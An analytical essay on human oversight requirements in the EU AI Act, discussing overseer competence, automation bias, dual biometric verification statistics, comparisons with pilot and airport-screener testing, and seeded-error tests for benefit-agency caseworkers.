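Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who let the result stand may have deferred to the system, or may have sensibly concluded that a difference of one interview doesn't prove unfairness.

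### Whether the disclaimer in Article 4 covers overseers

Under the new sentence in Article 4, organisations need not guarantee anyone's level of AI literacy. This raises the question of whether the benefit agency could rely on that sentence after giving oversight to a caseworker who was not competent to do it.

It probably could not. The sentence in the European Union's amending regulation begins with "This obligation", which refers to the literacy duty in the same paragraph. A law firm's briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls that duty a "binding obligation of means", so an organisation must take suitable steps but is not in breach just because they fail. Article 26(2) instead requires a result. Deployers must assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary competence, and an agency that assigns someone without it has not complied, even if it paid for training. The amending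 regulation changed Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26, and its recital on literacy does not mention overseers.

AI literacy and competence also cover different things. A caseworker could meet the Act's full definition of AI literacy, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, and still not know when someone who resigned is entitled to benefits.

The agency might reply that understanding AI is part of competence, and that it would be odd for one article to require a level of understanding that another expressly does not. This argument is somewhat persuasive for general knowledge about AI, but much less so for the ability to oversee a particular high-risk system, because the Act deliberately sets stricter rules for those systems.

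The amendment may still weaken Article 26 indirectly. That article sets no level of competence, and a court might have borrowed the "sufficient level" from the old Article 4, but that standard no longer exists. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply with the literacy duty, which could include self-monitoring but do not have to.

### Policies that nobody has tested

Ben Green objects to this approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Green also argues that an oversight requirement can make things worse, because it reassures the public and gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have had to justify. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate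 and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

*TechDispatch* makes a similar case from inside the EU's institutions, though it offers no legal interpretation. The assumptions it rejects include that automation does not influence human judgement, that explanations improve oversight, and that operators know what to do and are able to do it. One of its examples resembles the benefit agency. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even an adviser with perfect self-knowledge could have done little in those offices, so weak self-monitoring is only one reason oversight fails.

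*TechDispatch* recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume "automation by default" and treat the system as if it were operating on its own. This reverses the presumption that a decision counts as human because a person reviews it.

EU data protection law already contains something similar. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may still count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias. If the benefit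 agency's caseworkers almost always follow the system, their awareness may not prevent a court from treating the refusals as automated.

UK law also focuses more on the decision than on the overseer's state of mind. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording allows questions about what the reviewer actually did, but it does not set a test for the reviewer. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes their requirements as less specific than the EU's.

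### Two people checking the same match

Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match, and this is the only part of the article that does not depend on anyone doubting their own judgement.

How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each verifier accepts a share *p* of false matches, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

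Share of false matches that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of false matches. Two verifiers with that error rate would both accept about 2% of false matches if their errors were unrelated, and 8% if the correlation were 0.5. With a correlation of 1, they would both accept 14%, the same as one verifier alone.

Lookalike faces make some correlation between the two verifiers' errors likely, and the procedure can add more. The word "separately" suggests that neither verifier should rely on the other's answer, but both will usually know that the system has reported a match, which may influence them in the same direction. Each may also check less carefully because a colleague is checking too. A deployer could reduce the first problem by including some pairs of photographs known to show different people, and by not telling verifiers which pairs the system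 had matched. The deployer could also use the known pairs to measure how often both verifiers make the same mistake, which can't be worked out from their separate scores.

Requiring a second verifier to agree also means rejecting more true matches. The passport officers rejected 6% of valid photographs. If two such officers erred independently and both had to accept a match, they would reject about 12% of true matches. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest, but less so when the police are looking for a missing child.

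### Occupations that test their operators

In several safety-critical fields, regulators test people or equipment instead of presuming that operators will notice their own mistakes. European rules generally require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, where an examiner can make an engine fail. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year and a written exam in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years.

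Threat image projection software tests airport security screeners during ordinary work by inserting pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. The screener does not know which images are altered, and the software reveals the fake threat after the screener responds to it or misses it.

Makers of medical devices test the device instead of the individual user. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If one user in ten makes a mistake because of a confusing button, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 will do so (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Testing 15 people can therefore reveal many design problems, but that is far too few to show that almost every user will operate the device safely.

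| | What the assessors observe | What passes or fails | Place of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Flying, decisions and teamwork in simulated emergencies | The pilot | Partly visible in behaviour |
| Reactor operators | Diagnosis and control of simulated faults, and written answers | The operator | Not scored separately |
| X-ray screeners | Hits and misses on inserted threats | The screener, or the screening operation | Not scored |
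| Medical devices | Mistakes and near misses by typical users | The design | Interviews only |

Pilots' assessments come closest to covering self-knowledge. Examiners look at situation awareness, including whether a pilot notices and responds to signs of having lost track of what the aircraft is doing. This is monitoring and regulation in the sense used for the caseworker, but examiners judge it from behaviour and do not compare the pilot's confidence with accuracy. After device tests, researchers interview users about their mistakes and difficulties, and use the answers to improve the design, not to score the users' self-knowledge.

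None of these regimes relies on people to report that they are unfit for the task, which shows that a regulator can demand evidence of human performance without first working out how to measure metacognition. Self-knowledge may still matter in a cockpit, and regulators may leave it out only because they test what they know how to measure.

Repeated checks also have limits, because they can only cover failures that somebody has thought to include. Airline pilots are among the most frequently tested operators. The *TechDispatch* paper describes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated control system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Inadequate training and limited transparency left pilots struggling to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

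### Proposals for testing AI oversight

*How to Test for Compliance* describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

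The checklist takes few resources, but an agency can complete it without having good oversight. The benefit agency in the example could tick every box and still have caseworkers who approve everything. Testing provides real evidence, but it requires people who know how to design such studies, and the results may not carry over to another office or another version of the system. It is also unclear how often an agency should repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. That would miss an agency with perfect paperwork and poor oversight, so it would be safer to test a random sample of agencies as well.

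Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a definition that makes such tests easier to design. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to do so. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person rejects bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that, at best, the person and the system together outperform either alone.

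To test handover, the benefit agency might switch the system off and see whether caseworkers can still decide claims. To test error detection, it would give them files with known mistakes. To test synergy, it would have to compare caseworkers using the system with the system working alone, and some agencies might not like the result, because caseworkers could add more errors than they remove. For example, if the system is right in 95 of 100 files, a caseworker who catches three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four correct recommendations leaves the agency with six errors instead of five.

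Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who handles individual outputs from those who watch for patterns over weeks and those who enforce legal requirements. A manager can see that refusals have doubled since the last update even if no caseworker has noticed. Monitoring patterns in this way can catch a bias across hundreds of recommendations that each look plausible, but too late to help the first applicants.

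### Where the standards stand

The official documents do not yet settle which tests providers will have to run. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft European standard on human oversight came out on 7 August 2026 and the German public enquiry on it closed on 7 October. The draft covers automation bias, but according to its summary it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore repeat the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise, with detailed requirements for the provider but few for the agency that sets the workload.

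Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then change as evidence accumulates, and would also cover the opposite error of rejecting good advice from an algorithm. The drawback is that providers would face uncertainty, because they would have to judge for themselves which findings are solid.

Other guidance is provisional or has a different subject. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft international standard that was open for comment until February 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help organisations until the harmonised standards are ready. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them well. According to the website HumanXAI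 (2026), the consultation on that draft also invited suggestions for future guidelines on the requirements for such systems.

*How to Test for Compliance* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

### What 29 caught errors would show

A standard could require agencies to plant errors in their caseworkers' files. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that a caseworker detects more than 90% of such errors. A caseworker who detects exactly 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching all of *n* errors, which first falls below 5% at 29 errors (0.047, compared with 0.052 for 28). The smallest sufficient test therefore has 29 errors, and the caseworker must catch all of them.

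Even good overseers would often fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer, but it then has to be longer.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
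| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

The agency would need nearly 200 seeded errors to give a caseworker who catches 95% of errors an 80% chance of passing. Unlimited retakes would undermine the test, since a caseworker who catches 90% would have a 38% chance of passing the 29-error version at least once in ten attempts.

The agency also needs to include sound recommendations among the errors and limit how many of the sound ones the caseworker may reject. If one file in 20 contains a seeded error, 29 errors require 580 files, which is about three weeks' work at 40 files a day.

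This is no shorter than a test of metacognition, for which researchers recommend at least 400 decisions, but the result is much easier to use. A detection rate of 90% means that one known error in ten gets through, whereas a metacognitive efficiency of 0.8 has no such meaning for applicants and might well change if the test were repeated on another day. The agency also doesn't have to collect confidence ratings or wait for the caseworker to make enough mistakes of their own. It can put the seeded errors into ordinary work, as airports do.

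A detection test does not show why the caseworker succeeded. Someone could catch every error by following a routine, without any sense of when they are being swayed. If Article 14 is meant to protect the applicant, that hardly matters for the kinds of error in the test. It matters more for new kinds, because a routine that catches wrong dates may miss an outdated register, whereas a caseworker who senses that something is wrong might look further.

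### A cheaper test for the weakest overseers

Finding very weak overseers takes far fewer seeded errors than certifying good ones. Suppose that, of an agency's 200 caseworkers, 180 catch 95% of errors and 20 catch only 45%. The average is 90%, so the agency as a whole looks adequate. The agency tests each caseworker with five seeded errors and looks more closely at anyone who catches two or fewer. On average, this will pick out about 12 of the 20 weak caseworkers, and usually none of the others. If the agency repeats the test a few months later, it will have picked out about 17 of the 20 at least once.

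Five errors are too few to show that any particular caseworker is good, and the gap between the two groups in this example is large. But a regulator worried about the weakest caseworkers may not need to certify everyone. It could require agencies to run a short test regularly and act on the results.

### Objections to seeded errors

The most obvious drawback of seeded files is that they take caseworkers' time away from real applicants. Somebody also has to write each file, check it and make sure no letter goes out because of it. A small employer that uses a hiring system for six vacancies a year could not run such a test. The provider, which has many customers, could run it for them with typical users, much as device makers do. That would test the system's design and instructions, but not the employer's own staff.

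Artificial cases may also be too easy, because people who write fake files tend to include the mistakes that come to mind, which are often easy to spot. The agency could instead reuse real files whose errors were found through appeals, with the names and dates changed. These would still leave out errors that nobody has discovered.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hiding the test errors in normal work reduces this problem, though staff will know that some files are fake. If the practice is permanent, the extra care is a benefit rather than a distortion. The more serious problem is how often the errors appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. An exam with a mistake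 in every second file may therefore make a caseworker look much more vigilant than they are when real errors are rare. Realistic spacing would fix this, but at one error per 100 files, a test with 29 errors would need 2,900 files.

Caseworkers who fear that their employer will use the scores against them may overrule anything that looks slightly odd, which is another reason to limit unjustified rejections.

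### Designs that need less self-monitoring

An agency can also change the work so that less depends on caseworkers noticing the limits of their own judgement. For example, it can have them record a decision and a reason before the recommendation appears on screen, then send the case to a colleague if the decision and the recommendation differ. These cases get a second look even if the caseworker feels no doubt.

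Suppose the system is wrong in 5 files out of 100 and a caseworker working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the caseworker will disagree with four of the five wrong recommendations and 19 of the 95 right ones. The colleague would see 23 files, containing four of the five errors. A random selection of 23 files would contain about one error.

The real benefit would probably be smaller. If an outdated register misleads both the caseworker and the system, both will reach the same wrong answer. Months of exposure to a biased system may also have changed how the caseworker reads files, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests. And the colleague has to reach the right answer. Still, Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first, so order seems to matter.

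The main drawback is that the caseworker has to decide every file from scratch, which the agency may have bought the system to avoid. The agency could limit the procedure to recommended refusals, where a mistake leaves someone without income.

Another option is to hide the recommendation on a random tenth of files. Suppose caseworkers refuse benefit in 80% of files where they see a recommendation to refuse, and in 65% where that recommendation is hidden. Seeing it then adds about 15 refusals per 100 such files. With 500 hidden recommendations to refuse, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The comparison estimates how often caseworkers would have refused without the advice, which they cannot observe themselves. It does not identify which refusals the advice caused or show that they were wrong, so experienced staff would have to decide a sample from both groups again.

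Laux and Ruschemeier describe simpler changes that courts, particularly in the United States, have considered for reducing racial and gender bias. These include slowing decisions down, simplifying the task, and keeping records of decisions that could reveal a pattern. They point out that some measures can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and that the Act is needlessly limited because it mentions only awareness.

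Providers could already introduce some of these designs under the current text. Article 14(3) lets them specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use. If those instructions required caseworkers to decide before seeing the recommendation, the benefit agency would have to organise the work that way. But providers have little commercial reason to include such a requirement, because it would make their product slower to use than a competitor's.
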